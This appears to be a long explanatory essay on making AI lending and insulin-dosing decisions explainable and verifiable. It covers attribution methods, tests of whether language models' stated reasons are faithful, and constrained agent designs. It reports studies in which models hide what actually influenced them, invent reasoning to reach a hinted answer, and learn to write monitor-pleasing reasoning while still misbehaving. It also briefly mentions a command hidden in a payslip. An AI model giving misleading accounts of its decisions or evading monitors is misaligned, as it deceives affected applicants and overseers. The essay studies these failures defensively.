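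A lender has to group related factors before calculating their Shapley values. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* points out that the Shapley value of a group generally differs from the sum of its members' values. Suppose a model refuses people only if they have a short credit file and do badly on both of two measures of card debt. Compared with someone who has none of these problems, each factor accounts for a third of the refusal, so adding up the two debt measures makes card debt the main reason, with two thirds. If the lender treats card debt as one group from the start, card debt and the short file account for half each.

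### Models that need no separate explanation

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that, for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining black boxes (models whose workings nobody can follow) and use models that are interpretable by design. She reasoned that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, since an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also disputed that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, at least for data organised into meaningful factors, as credit records are. Her team reported that its interpretable model for a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO came close to the accuracy of the best black boxes on about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit.

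The FinRegLab study gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost by using a simple model. Across pairs of one borrower who defaulted and one who didn't, the logistic regression rated the defaulter as riskier 82.0% of the time, and the best complex model did so 87.1% of the time. The difference of about five percentage points matters, but not all of it comes from the logistic regression's simple form, because that model also had far fewer factors to work with.

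One of the companies designed its model to be interpretable and used only 20 factors. The study doesn't report which of the six company scores was this model's, but the lowest was 84.4%, so the model lost at most 2.7 points. This gives Rudin's side some support, but the company's method was proprietary, and the researchers did not test whether people could follow the model.

Supposedly interpretable models can also make people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes, as happened in an experiment cited by Krishna and colleagues. Explaining such a model's output still requires choosing a baseline, as the scorecard with two correct answers showed. But if a model only adds up points, the order of the switches doesn't matter, and nobody has to decide how to split a joint effect.

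On these figures, many lenders may find that a black box gains too little accuracy to justify the trouble of explaining it.

### An honest way to use attributions

A lender that uses a black-box model should choose its explanation method, settings, groups of factors and baseline before it sees the refusals, and apply the same choices to every applicant. A baseline near the approval threshold is the easiest to defend.

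The lender should then test the stated reasons by changing the inputs. For a random sample of refusals, it can reset each group of factors to its baseline value, alone and in pairs, and check that the groups named as reasons affect the score more than the others do. With 30 groups, this means 465 model runs per refusal, or 232,500 for a sample of 500, which requires little computing power for most credit models.

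The lender should also run a second method and tell its reviewers and supervisors how often the main reasons differ. *The Attribution Impossibility* includes a template for disclosing instability. If the two methods identify different factors and both factors pass the test, the letter to the applicant can list both without explaining the methods. If the methods keep giving different results and the tests don't resolve the difference, the lender has a good reason to return to a simpler model.

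Finally, the lender shouldn't present an explanation as evidence that the decision was right. If a credit model had received the self-employed woman's misread income, SHAP would correctly identify low income as the reason for refusing her. The EU's revised consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, lets borrowers assessed by automated means ask for a review of the decision as well as an explanation, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026).

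This procedure doesn't suit the loan agent well, because the agent has no fixed list of factors to reset. Attribution methods can score individual words instead, but their results differ even more on text. When Krishna and colleagues applied them to a program that sorts short news items by topic, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. The bank can also ask the agent to write out its reasons, which is far more convenient than scoring thousands of words.

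## Whether a language model can report why it decided

If the bank asks the loan agent why it refused someone, the agent will answer clearly and courteously. It learned to write from a vast amount of text in which people give sensible reasons for things, so it could answer just as fluently if the refusal had a different cause, and its fluency is therefore no evidence that the answer is true.

The bank could base its refusal letter on three kinds of text. The first is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The second is an explanation that the agent gives when the bank asks about a decision it has already made. The third is a draft of the letter that a second model writes from the file and the decision.

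A language model writes a few characters at a time, and all the text so far influences what comes next. The model's stated reasons can therefore help produce a decision only if it writes them first. But the earlier text also includes the application, so an applicant's postcode can affect the decision directly without appearing in the stated reasons. It can also bias those reasons, so that the model treats the same income as too low for one applicant and adequate for another. A second model asked to explain the decision took no part in it and can only infer the reason from the record.

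### One applicant, two postcodes

The usual test of faithfulness is to change one thing in the input, then check whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the thing that was changed. Suppose the agent refuses a woman who earns $3,400 a month and gives "insufficient income" as the reason. Bank staff make one copy of her file with an address in a richer district, and another with her own address but payslips for $4,400. They run each version 100 times because the agent's decisions vary from run to run.

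| Version of the file | Refusals in 100 runs | Reason given in every refusal | Runs that mention the postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | Insufficient income | 0 |
| Richer postcode, same income | 30 | Insufficient income | 0 |
| Original postcode, higher income | 10 | Insufficient income | 0 |

Income is a real reason, since a higher income prevents most of the refusals. But changing her address to a richer district prevents 50 of the 80, and the agent never mentions her address. In the 70 runs where it approved her at the richer address, it described the same $3,400 as adequate. A letter that gives only her income would be half true, and she would have no reason to suspect that her address had counted against her. A lawyer who collected a thousand such letters would find income given as the only reason.

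Two runs of her unchanged file would give different decisions 32% of the time, so a reversal between one run of each version could easily be chance. Staff should also change something that ought not to matter, such as the house number, to check that editing the file doesn't by itself affect the agent's decisions.

### Tests on loans, jobs and patients

Real models behave in much the same way. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models decide 2,500 invented loan applications, and also job and university applications. One model proposed features that might influence the decisions and, for each feature, wrote two versions of each application that differed in that feature. The researchers then looked for features that shifted decisions but that the models cited in their reasoning in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

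Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In its reasoning, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejected application and as outweighed by good credit in the approved one. Across all the applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. Five of the seven models tested favoured women by about two points, usually without saying so. Two favoured applicants who wrote formally by three to four points, a bias few banks would think to check for.

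These averages are small, but a shift of 3.7 points could mean that the hidden feature has no effect on most applicants and decides the outcome for a few near the borderline. For those few, it would be a principal reason for the decision.

When Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants, their method caught 34 of 40 hidden preferences. The method has two weaknesses. The rewritten applications may differ in more than the intended feature, and a factor counts as mentioned even if the model only dismisses it. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, often noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant to the loan, but the background may still have affected its decision.

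*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) scores a model's explanations by how closely the factors they mention match the factors that affect its answers. A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. In the paper's opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials, and still did in 70% after the researchers swapped the candidates' genders. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

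On questions from medical licensing exams, the three models Matton and colleagues tested scored between 0.30 and 0.50. One question described a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food and fluids. Of all the facts in the question, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer, but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always cited her vital signs, which had little effect. The study used only 30 questions for each task, so the scores are rough, and all three models are now old.

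### How much the explanations help

Mayne, Kang and colleagues report the most favourable results in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, about topics such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different case, first without that model's explanation and then with it.

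Every model's explanations reduced prediction errors by between 11% and 37%. If a predictor was right 80% of the time without explanations, a 35% reduction in errors would raise that to 87%. The explanations therefore contain information about how the models decide, though most of the errors remained.

Some explanations made predictions worse. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

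If a bank sent 10,000 refusal letters a year, even the best of these rates, 6%, would mean that about 600 letters strongly misled the reader. The bank could not accept that without further checks. This comparison is rough, because Mayne and colleagues did not test refusal letters, and some of the wrong predictions came from models that answer the same question inconsistently.

### Hidden hints

Researchers first documented the problem by planting hints in prompts (reviewed in Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*). In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning and instead justified whichever answer they had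 picked.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length by putting an answer into the prompt as a hint. When the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given the hint "4" for a trigonometry problem and invented arithmetic that led to 4.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, searched for keywords in the output of open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. Acknowledgments of hints appeared in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in the answer shown to the user only about 28.6% of the time. A keyword search can't reliably distinguish a mention from an honest account of influence, so the 87.5% figure may be too high. Even so, a bank that throws away the reasoning and bases its letters on the final answer probably loses its best evidence of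 why the model decided as it did. The bank should ask the vendor whether it will receive the full reasoning or only a summary.

These figures are less informative about the newest models, which often ignore planted hints. When a model ignores a hint, there is no influence for it to report, but a postcode may still affect its decisions. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement, made when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable dedicated tests of faithful reasoning.

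### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a language model's written reasoning isn't an explanation of its decision unless someone has checked it. A model does many calculations in parallel but writes its reasoning as a single sequence of sentences, so the text can leave out much of what produced the answer. The text can also include steps that didn't affect the answer. For example, if a model writes that 144 is 12 times 12 before giving the square root of 144, deleting that step may not change its answer, because it can also recall the answer from memory.

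*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applies this kind of deletion test more widely. It reports that single steps were necessary less than 18% of the time for general-purpose models, but 74–88% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini on five of six tasks. The high figures are good evidence that some models depend on what they write. The low figure is weaker evidence that others don't, since a model can often restore a deleted step on an easy question.

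The opposing view is that a chain of thought is informative when the model can't do the task without it. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, gave models mathematics problems they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. The models often failed to mention simple clues.

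Both sides can be right, but METR's result helps little with credit decisions. An agent needs written reasoning to add up eleven months of irregular income, and that reasoning is probably a good record of how it reached the total. But it can react to a postcode, a surname or a clumsy sentence without writing anything down, and most of the factors a lender would most like to keep out of a decision are of this kind.

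In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests mislabel incomplete accounts as unfaithful. In some models, more than half of the reasoning labelled unfaithful counted as faithful on other tests. Their objection to the word "unfaithful" is fair, since any short account leaves things out. But it doesn't help the bank much, because an account that is accurate about income but omits the postcode still leaves out a principal reason.

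Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful. A loan officer can judge whether a refusal is justified by checking the agent's argument against the payslips, and a good argument justifies the refusal however the agent reached it. The applicant's letter is different because its purpose is to report how the decision was made.

### Can a model look inward?

A model might explain its decisions better than an outsider could if it had some access to its own workings that the outsider lacks. Mayne and colleagues found signs of this in a small but consistent advantage for models' explanations of their own answers. When they replaced a model's explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer, the share of prediction errors that the explanations removed fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

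In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers test this more directly by inserting the internal pattern for a concept into a running model and asking it to report on its internal state. The models sometimes reported accurately, but the paper warns that apparent introspection is often an illusion. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) considers even the conclusion that models sometimes introspect too strong, because a model can report correctly on itself without having examined itself. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the overall evidence as mixed. For example, a model's judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched its own internal probabilities no better than other models' judgements did.

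In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found a clear mismatch between its computation and its explanation. According to Barez and colleagues, the model partly relied on something like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits column by column and carrying the one, as explained in schoolbooks, many of which were presumably in its training data.

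People also give wrong reasons for their decisions. The same survey describes experiments from the 1970s in which participants confidently explained their choices with reasons that were shown not to have caused them. A loan officer who writes "insufficient income" may also have reacted to the address. The law has long relied on loan officers' accounts, so it would be odd to reject a model's account merely because the model can be wrong about itself. Unlike the officer, though, the agent won't remember a file it has already seen, so the bank can test it by showing it the same file 100 times with a different postcode.

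### Training a model to give truer reasons

Training can improve a language model's reports of why it decided, at least in narrow settings. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) had two versions of GPT-4o make choices on behalf of characters, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight each model gave each attribute, then asked the models to state those weights. Training the models on other examples of such reports raised the correlation between stated and estimated weights from 0.46 to 0.71 in one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the other. A correlation of 0.7 still leaves about half the variation in the weights unexplained.

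Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models on pairs of questions, one with a cue such as a professor's opinion and one without. A second model read the first model's reasoning on the version with the cue and predicted its answer to the version without it. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to acknowledge the cue, and the researchers trained it on the successful rewrites. They penalised it for hiding or inventing the cue's influence, but not for following the cue.

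This raised a score for detecting the influence of cues by 35 points, but it raised the accuracy of predictions on more general changes to the question by only 2 points. The improvement did not carry over to cues that count against an answer. This could matter for refusals, where the hidden factor counts against the applicant, though nobody has tested this on loans.

Some kinds of training can make a model's stated reasoning less reliable. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor. The model learned to write such reasoning while it continued to misbehave. If a bank corrects its agent every time the agent's reasoning mentions a postcode, the agent may keep using the postcode but stop mentioning it.

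### Reading the model's internal workings

If a model's own account of its decision is unreliable, the bank might try to read the reasons directly from the model's internal states. One recent technique, the natural language autoencoder, uses two other models. The first describes an internal state in English, and the second tries to rebuild the state from that description. Researchers train the two together to make the rebuilt state as close as possible to the original.

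A description can pass that test without being true. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that these descriptions make verifiably false claims about the text the model was reading, and that further training does not make such claims less common. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which a related method's descriptions picked out the right internal state from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Descriptions can identify states this reliably without describing them accurately. In the same experiment, simple classifiers sorted the states into categories better than the descriptions did.

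A refusal letter based on such a description could cite a debt that isn't in the applicant's file. The technique may still help staff decide what to test. If the descriptions keep mentioning the applicant's neighbourhood, staff have a good reason to try other postcodes. But the technique requires access to the model's internal states, which the bank's vendor may not provide.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) used no translation, and instead compared which parts of a model were active when it made a decision and when it reported on that decision. The two patterns were much more alike in models that reported their preferences faithfully. A vendor might one day use this comparison to certify that a model's reports deserve some trust, but so far it has worked only in a restricted laboratory setting.

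### When a second model writes the letter

A second model can write a good letter if fixed rules made the decision and the model is given those rules. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested how well 20 models explained refusals made by rule systems, some of which were based on the US rules for food assistance, student aid and public housing. Depending on the model, 74% to 97% of the explanations named a rule that had actually led to the refusal.

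Many applicants had broken several rules, each enough to refuse them. One family had too many assets for public housing and also owned a suitable home. The model Gemma 4 12B told them only about the assets. If they had spent the money and applied again, the housing authority would have refused them because of the home. The strongest models, including Claude Opus 5.5, did much better. In 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons, they cited enough facts that changing those facts could have reversed the decision. The weaker models improved when asked for every rule that applied.

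As with credit models, a faithfulness test that changes one factor at a time would miss both of the family's reasons, so an examiner has to change both factors together.

None of this works if the loan agent made the decision by its own judgement. The record then contains a file, a refusal and perhaps the agent's stated reason. A second model can rephrase that reason, or read the file and work out why a sensible lender might have refused. Working out a reason from the file is especially dangerous, because the refusal letter will be plausible and well supported by documents but may have no connection with the agent's decision.

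### What the bank could put in a letter

Regulation B requires the factors actually considered. For an agent, the most workable reading is that a factor counts if changing it, alone or together with others, would have changed the decision. None of the three texts can meet that standard on its own. Reasoning written before the decision is the best starting point, particularly for calculations. An explanation written afterwards can suggest other factors to test, and a second model can turn the reasons that pass the tests into a readable letter.

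The tests are affordable. The bank could take 500 refusals, make ten altered copies of each file, and run each copy and the original 20 times. Some copies would change the facts given as reasons for the refusal, and others would change things that should not matter, such as the postcode, the name or the writing style. That comes to 110,000 runs, or $11,000 if a run costs 10 cents. Twenty runs per version would be enough to detect, in a single file, an effect as large as the one in the postcode example. A shift of three or four points would be detectable only across the whole sample.

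The list of changes will never be complete. Arcuschin and colleagues had a model read 30 sample applications and suggest changes to test, which is a sensible way to find less obvious ones, but an agent may still respond to something that no person or model suggests. Testing a sample of letters also can't show that the rest are accurate. For a borderline refusal, the bank should run the tests on that applicant's own file before it sends the letter.

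The lender should not send the agent's reason if changing the stated factors, separately and together, doesn't change the decision, or if changing an unstated factor substantially affects it. There is also a problem if the agent refuses the same file in only half its runs, because "insufficient income" would then give the applicant the false impression that the judgement was settled.

Adding "postcode" to the letter would make it more accurate, but the bank may be unable to defend a refusal based on postcode. The bank would do better to set the agent's decision aside and have a loan officer decide from the original documents, without seeing what the agent wrote. If the officer also refuses, the letter can give the officer's reasons, because the officer made the decision. If the officer only approves the agent's refusal, the bank still has to explain the agent's decision.

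## Limiting what an agent may do, and keeping the proof valid after updates

Instead of handing every refusal to a loan officer, the bank could let fixed rules make the decision and use the language model only to read documents and write to applicants. The bank would then need to prove that the model copies figures correctly and that the rules are sound, which is much easier than proving that a language model makes good lending decisions.

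The Californian company UpDoc took this approach with a diabetes app, which the FDA cleared on 23 December 2025.

### An insulin app with fixed rules

A clinician enters a treatment plan for a patient with type 2 diabetes. The plan sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target range for blood sugar and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient then speaks or types into the app to report blood sugar readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the software computes insulin instructions from the clinician's plan.

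The company's summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, describes several limits. No adjustment changes the dose by more than 20% unless the clinician chooses otherwise. Repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and directs the patient to seek medical attention.

The FDA's decision summary has only the words "Not applicable" under both clinical studies and non-clinical performance. The agency relied on software documentation and on human factors studies, in which patients and clinicians showed they could do the critical tasks safely. It also relied on substantial equivalence to the d-Nav System, an older insulin calculator that patients operate with a keypad.

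This is reasonable evidence for the dosing rules, because a clinician sets them and anyone can check the arithmetic. There is much less evidence about the conversation. Neither summary reports how often the app mishears a number, although voice and chat are among the main differences between UpDoc and d-Nav. The FDA has reviewed more evidence for other insulin software. Before clearing Insulet's automated insulin dosing software, SmartAdjust, for people with type 2 diabetes, it reviewed data from 289 people who had used the software for 13 weeks.

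UpDoc's publicity describes a more ambitious product than the FDA's documents do. In June, UpDoc (2026) announced the first FDA-cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models", and described a platform that adjusts medication, arranges laboratory tests and records its work in the patient's file. The FDA's documents cover insulin instructions and do not name a language model. Innolitics was at first unsure whether the announcement referred to the December clearance or a newer one (*First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, 2026). The law firm Steptoe treats it as the December clearance.

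A later report conflicts with the company's claim. After the FDA published its August discussion paper, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI. The FDA may not count a product as generative when its language model only handles conversation, or the spokesperson may have been mistaken. Either way, the clearance is not evidence that a language model can safely choose an insulin dose, because fixed rules choose the dose in this product.

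### What a developer can prove about each part

Suppose a dosing rule uses only the latest blood sugar reading and the current dose. With 461 possible readings and 100 possible doses, a computer can try all 46,100 combinations in under a second. If the rule never changes the dose by more than 20%, the developer has proved the limit. Because every case has been tested, the developer doesn't need to estimate a failure rate from a record of clean tests.

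As a rule takes more inputs, there are soon too many combinations to test. Formal verification can still prove a statement about all of them by reasoning about the program instead of running it on each one.

The same technique works for permissions. The bank can place a separate program between the agent and its other systems to check every action the agent requests against a written policy. In December 2025 Amazon announced such a service for AI agents, which uses its policy language, Cedar. The bank could write one rule that permits the agent to request documents and another that forbids it from sending refusals. Cedar blocks every action that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action always overrides one that permits it. Amazon's engineers proved both properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. A related tool can compare two versions of a policy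 and either prove that the new one allows nothing the old one blocked or give an example of an action that only the new one allows.

The proofs in Lean are about a model of Cedar. Customers run separate code, which the engineers test against the model on large numbers of random inputs. A Cedar check is still far stronger than instructing the agent not to send refusals, because the agent may ignore an instruction. The check blocks the letter even if an applicant has hidden a command in a payslip, as long as the agent has no other way to send it.

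None of these proofs covers the facts that go into the rules. Innolitics points out that the greatest risk from the language model in a design like UpDoc's is that it extracts the wrong facts. Suppose a patient with a target range of 80 to 130 reads out "one-fifteen" and the app records 150. The patient needs no change, but the rules raise the dose, as the plan requires for a reading of 150. The 20% limit makes one such error less dangerous. But if the app keeps making this error with the same patient and the plan allows an increase every three days, four increases would double the dose in under two weeks, unless the clinician's maximum stopped them first.

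An agent can also do harm just by talking. If a patient asks whether to skip insulin before an operation and the model gives bad advice, the dosing rules don't apply. Developers can restrict the model to approved answers on such topics, but the model must first recognise the topic.

Finally, the rules themselves may be wrong. A clinician might enter a maximum dose of 100 units instead of 10. General Motors' finance company ignored Terry Fischl's mortgage payments, and a program that applied the company's rule perfectly would have ignored them too. Verification can show that software follows a policy, but someone has to compare the policy with what happens to patients or borrowers.

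### The loan agent with a smaller job

In the new design, the loan agent reads an application and fills in a fixed form, with fields such as monthly income, existing debt payments and the dates of any missed payments. It records the document and line each figure came from. The applicant sees the completed form and can correct it. Ordinary software then applies the bank's lending rules to the form.

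| Part | Its job | What the bank can establish | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Fills in the form and writes to applicants | Its error rate for each field, from a sample of files | It misreads an unusual document or gives bad advice |
| Lending rules | Approve, refuse or refer to an officer | That the software applies the rules correctly to every possible form | The rules turn away good borrowers |
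| Permissions | Stop the agent from sending decisions or closing files | That no request from the agent can do either | The agent reaches those systems by another route |
| Action checks | Limit repeated requests for documents | That a third request for the same document always goes to an employee | The agent describes the same document in two different ways |

The self-employed woman would have fared better under this design. Suppose she earns $12,000 a quarter, or $4,000 a month, and the model again records the $12,000 as her annual income. Her form would now show $1,000 a month, and she would probably notice the error. The software could also compare the figure with the deposits on her bank statements and send the file to an officer if the two differ widely.

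If both safeguards failed, the bank could still find the reason for her refusal. One of its rules is that debt payments, including those on the new loan, may not exceed 40% of income. Hers would be $1,000 a month, which is 25% of her real income but 100% of the recorded figure, so the software refuses her and stores the rule, the figures and the result. The bank can tell her in the letter that her debt payments are too high for her income, and that it used an income of $1,000 a month. The reason is true in that it produced the refusal, and the letter gives her what she needs to show that the refusal was wrong.

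The software refused her by applying rules to the stored form, so the bank can explain the refusal without examining the model. Anyone with the form and the same version of the rules can reproduce the decision. If an applicant fails several rules, the software can list them all. Giving reasons would still be difficult for a bank that uses a scorecard instead of pass-or-fail rules, because it would have to choose whom to compare the applicant with.

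It does make hidden influences much easier to test for. An applicant's postcode could still affect how the model reads an unclear payslip. But the income on a payslip has a correct value, unlike the decision on a borderline loan, so the bank can change the postcode on a thousand files and count any resulting change in the income field as a mistake.

The benefit depends on keeping the fields factual. The applicant's letter explained that a divorce had caused last year's missed payments. If the form had a field for "credible explanation, yes or no", the bank would still apply its rules mechanically, but the decision would depend on the model's opinion of the letter, and the bank would again be unable to say what had produced that opinion. The model could instead record the date of the divorce and the months of the missed payments. The bank would then need a rule about divorces, or an officer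 to read the letter.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

All this evidence is about one version of the system. Under US device law, a manufacturer must normally submit a new notification before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The exception is a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can later make those changes without a new notification. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

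UpDoc has one. The FDA's decision summary announces six categories of change but lists five, which is also the number in the company's summary:

- adjustments to default values and clinical definitions, such as the maximum dose a clinician can set or the symptoms that count as low blood sugar
- new insulin products
- additional dosing features, such as carbohydrate counting
- changes to the interface, including new languages
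- new ways to enter or import data

Before UpDoc releases any of these changes, the new version must pass every automated test, including regression tests, which check that whatever worked before still works. The dosing logic must remain deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose. Imported readings must match manually entered ones exactly. Clinical experts also review the changes, and the company must tell users about them. UpDoc breaks the law if it departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety and doesn't submit a new notification.

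It is sensible to require a 100% pass rate from the dosing software, because a single failure means someone has broken something. But a test that allows no errors would fail many good language models, just as it would fail many good loan agents. For the language model in this product, it would be more honest to set an error limit in advance than to demand perfection.

The FDA classes new languages, such as Spanish and Mandarin, as interface changes, alongside new colours and icons. That is reasonable for menus, but if the new language extends to the spoken conversation, the app has to recognise numbers in Mandarin, and English recordings can't test that. The plan calls for a risk-based study of human factors, which could catch recognition errors if UpDoc includes enough Mandarin speakers.

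A series of approved changes could also make a device very different from the one the FDA reviewed. The FDA's August 2025 guidance includes a safeguard against this, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). A competitor that claims equivalence to a device with a change plan must compare its product with that device as it was before the planned changes. It can use the updated version for the comparison only if the FDA has cleared that version separately.

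None of UpDoc's listed categories covers replacing a language model. Such a change may be difficult to describe in advance, unlike a new insulin product, because a manufacturer can't know how next year's model will differ from this year's. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes a tension between change plans and generative AI. A plan could instead specify the test that any replacement must pass, which may be the most a manufacturer can promise.

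### When the vendor changes the model

The vendor, rather than the bank or the device maker, may decide when the model changes. After an update, a loan agent may read payslips differently even though nobody at the bank has changed anything. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's quality rules require new verification after a design change, but a generative system's performance may drift without any distinct change to trigger that verification.

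The simplest defence is version pinning, in which the bank's software requests a specific version of the model and the vendor promises not to change that version. This only postpones the problem, because vendors retire old versions. Pinning also may not cover the filters and other software that the vendor runs around the model. A bank that downloads an open-weight model can keep it unchanged indefinitely, but must run and secure it itself.

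The contract should therefore require notice of updates early enough for the bank to test the replacement. Hall Render also recommends terms on audit rights, incident reporting and contingency plans. A small clinic or bank may lack the bargaining power to get these terms.

Repeat testing can reveal changes that the vendor doesn't announce. In *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), Innolitics recounts asking the FDA in 2024 whether running the same test every night would be enough to detect such changes. Innolitics is hardly neutral, since it sells this kind of engineering work and wants the FDA to accept less evidence before launch in return for more monitoring. A nightly test is still an easy way to notice a large change, but it is much worse at finding a small one. If an update makes the agent misread 1 file in 1,000, all of an unusual type, a test set of 500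 random files has only about a 39% chance of containing even one of the misread files. Running the same files again the next night doesn't improve the odds. To find the fault, the bank has to keep adding new files, and someone has to establish the correct answers for them.

The narrow design makes changing the model much less work. The proofs about the lending rules and the permissions still hold because they don't depend on the model, so the bank needs to repeat only the tests of reading and conversation. To test reading, officers can record the correct figures for 3,000 files once, and a computer can compare each new model's answers with theirs. Finding no errors in 3,000 files would again support a claim that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, under the usual assumptions. The bank should replace some of the files each time, or its developers will gradually tune the agent to the test.

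Device makers also know too little about the models they buy. The FDA has asked for comments on a voluntary master file for foundation models. A model's developer would send the agency confidential information, such as the training data, known failures, performance across patient groups and commitments to give notice of updates. With the developer's permission, a device maker could then refer to the file without necessarily seeing it. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, told MedTech Dive that the idea resembles the way the FDA handles drug capsules, whose manufacturer may want to share the recipe with the regulator but not with the drug company.

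The file would mainly save the FDA from reviewing the same model again for every product built on it. It would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that the finished product is safe and effective. A capsule maker has a reason to submit such a file because it needs drug companies' business. The developer of a general-purpose model has less reason, since medical devices are probably a tiny market for it, and Innolitics reports that the FDA recognises this "limited incentive to disclose". A voluntary file would help with updates only if the developer kept it current.

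Bank regulators have proposed nothing similar. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies advise banks to validate vendors' models, either themselves or through an outside party, to keep checking that the models remain accurate and fit for purpose, and to document any customisation. This would be good advice for the loan agent, but the guidance may not apply to any part of it. It excludes generative AI, as well as deterministic rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. If the bank's managers chose the 40% limit without such a theory, both halves of the redesigned agent could be excluded. The rules would probably count as a model if the bank derived them from repayment records. The bank should test both halves in either case.

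### What a narrow design gives up

One objection is that limiting an agent this way removes what makes it useful. Banks could apply a 40% limit long before language models existed. A language-model agent can read a letter about a divorce, notice that the missed payments stopped when the house was sold, and rate the applicant a better risk than they would be on the figures alone. Rules fixed in advance can't do that for circumstances nobody anticipated.

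UpDoc's history suggests that much of the value may come from adjusting doses often, rather than from clever rules. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, tested an earlier voice application with 32 adults at Stanford. Users reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days with standard care, and took their insulin more reliably. Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) attributes the benefit of such tools to small, frequent adjustments in place of months of waiting for an appointment. The trial was small, however, and two of the researchers later founded UpDoc, so a larger independent trial is desirable.

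The loan agent could save most of the staff's time in the same way. If 850 of 1,000 weekly applications fit the rules and officers spend 15 minutes on each of the other 150, the bank needs 37.5 officer hours a week, which cost $2,250 at $60 an hour. That is a modest cost for decisions the bank can explain. But applicants who are self-employed, recently divorced or new to the country will more often be among the 150, who will wait longer than everyone else unless the bank employs enough officers.

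The reply is weaker for work that has no adequate rules. Nobody can write a fixed procedure for diagnosing a patient with six vague symptoms, and an agent that may only fill in the form leaves the difficult part to the doctor. Developers can sometimes let the AI make the judgement and measure the results instead. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* reports a randomised trial of 149 adults with type 2 diabetes, in which patients whose treatment followed an AI system's insulin advice controlled their blood sugar no worse than patients treated by senior specialists. A developer with evidence like that has less need to keep the AI out of dosing decisions.

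Commercial pressure will push companies to give models more of the decision, whether or not the evidence supports it. Steptoe expects the companies that follow UpDoc to do this a little more with each new product. Under the equivalence route, each could argue that its product differs only slightly from the last. The FDA should ask for new evidence once the model's judgement, rather than a clinician's rule, can change the dose.

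## Testing a whole agent in stages and arguing from the results

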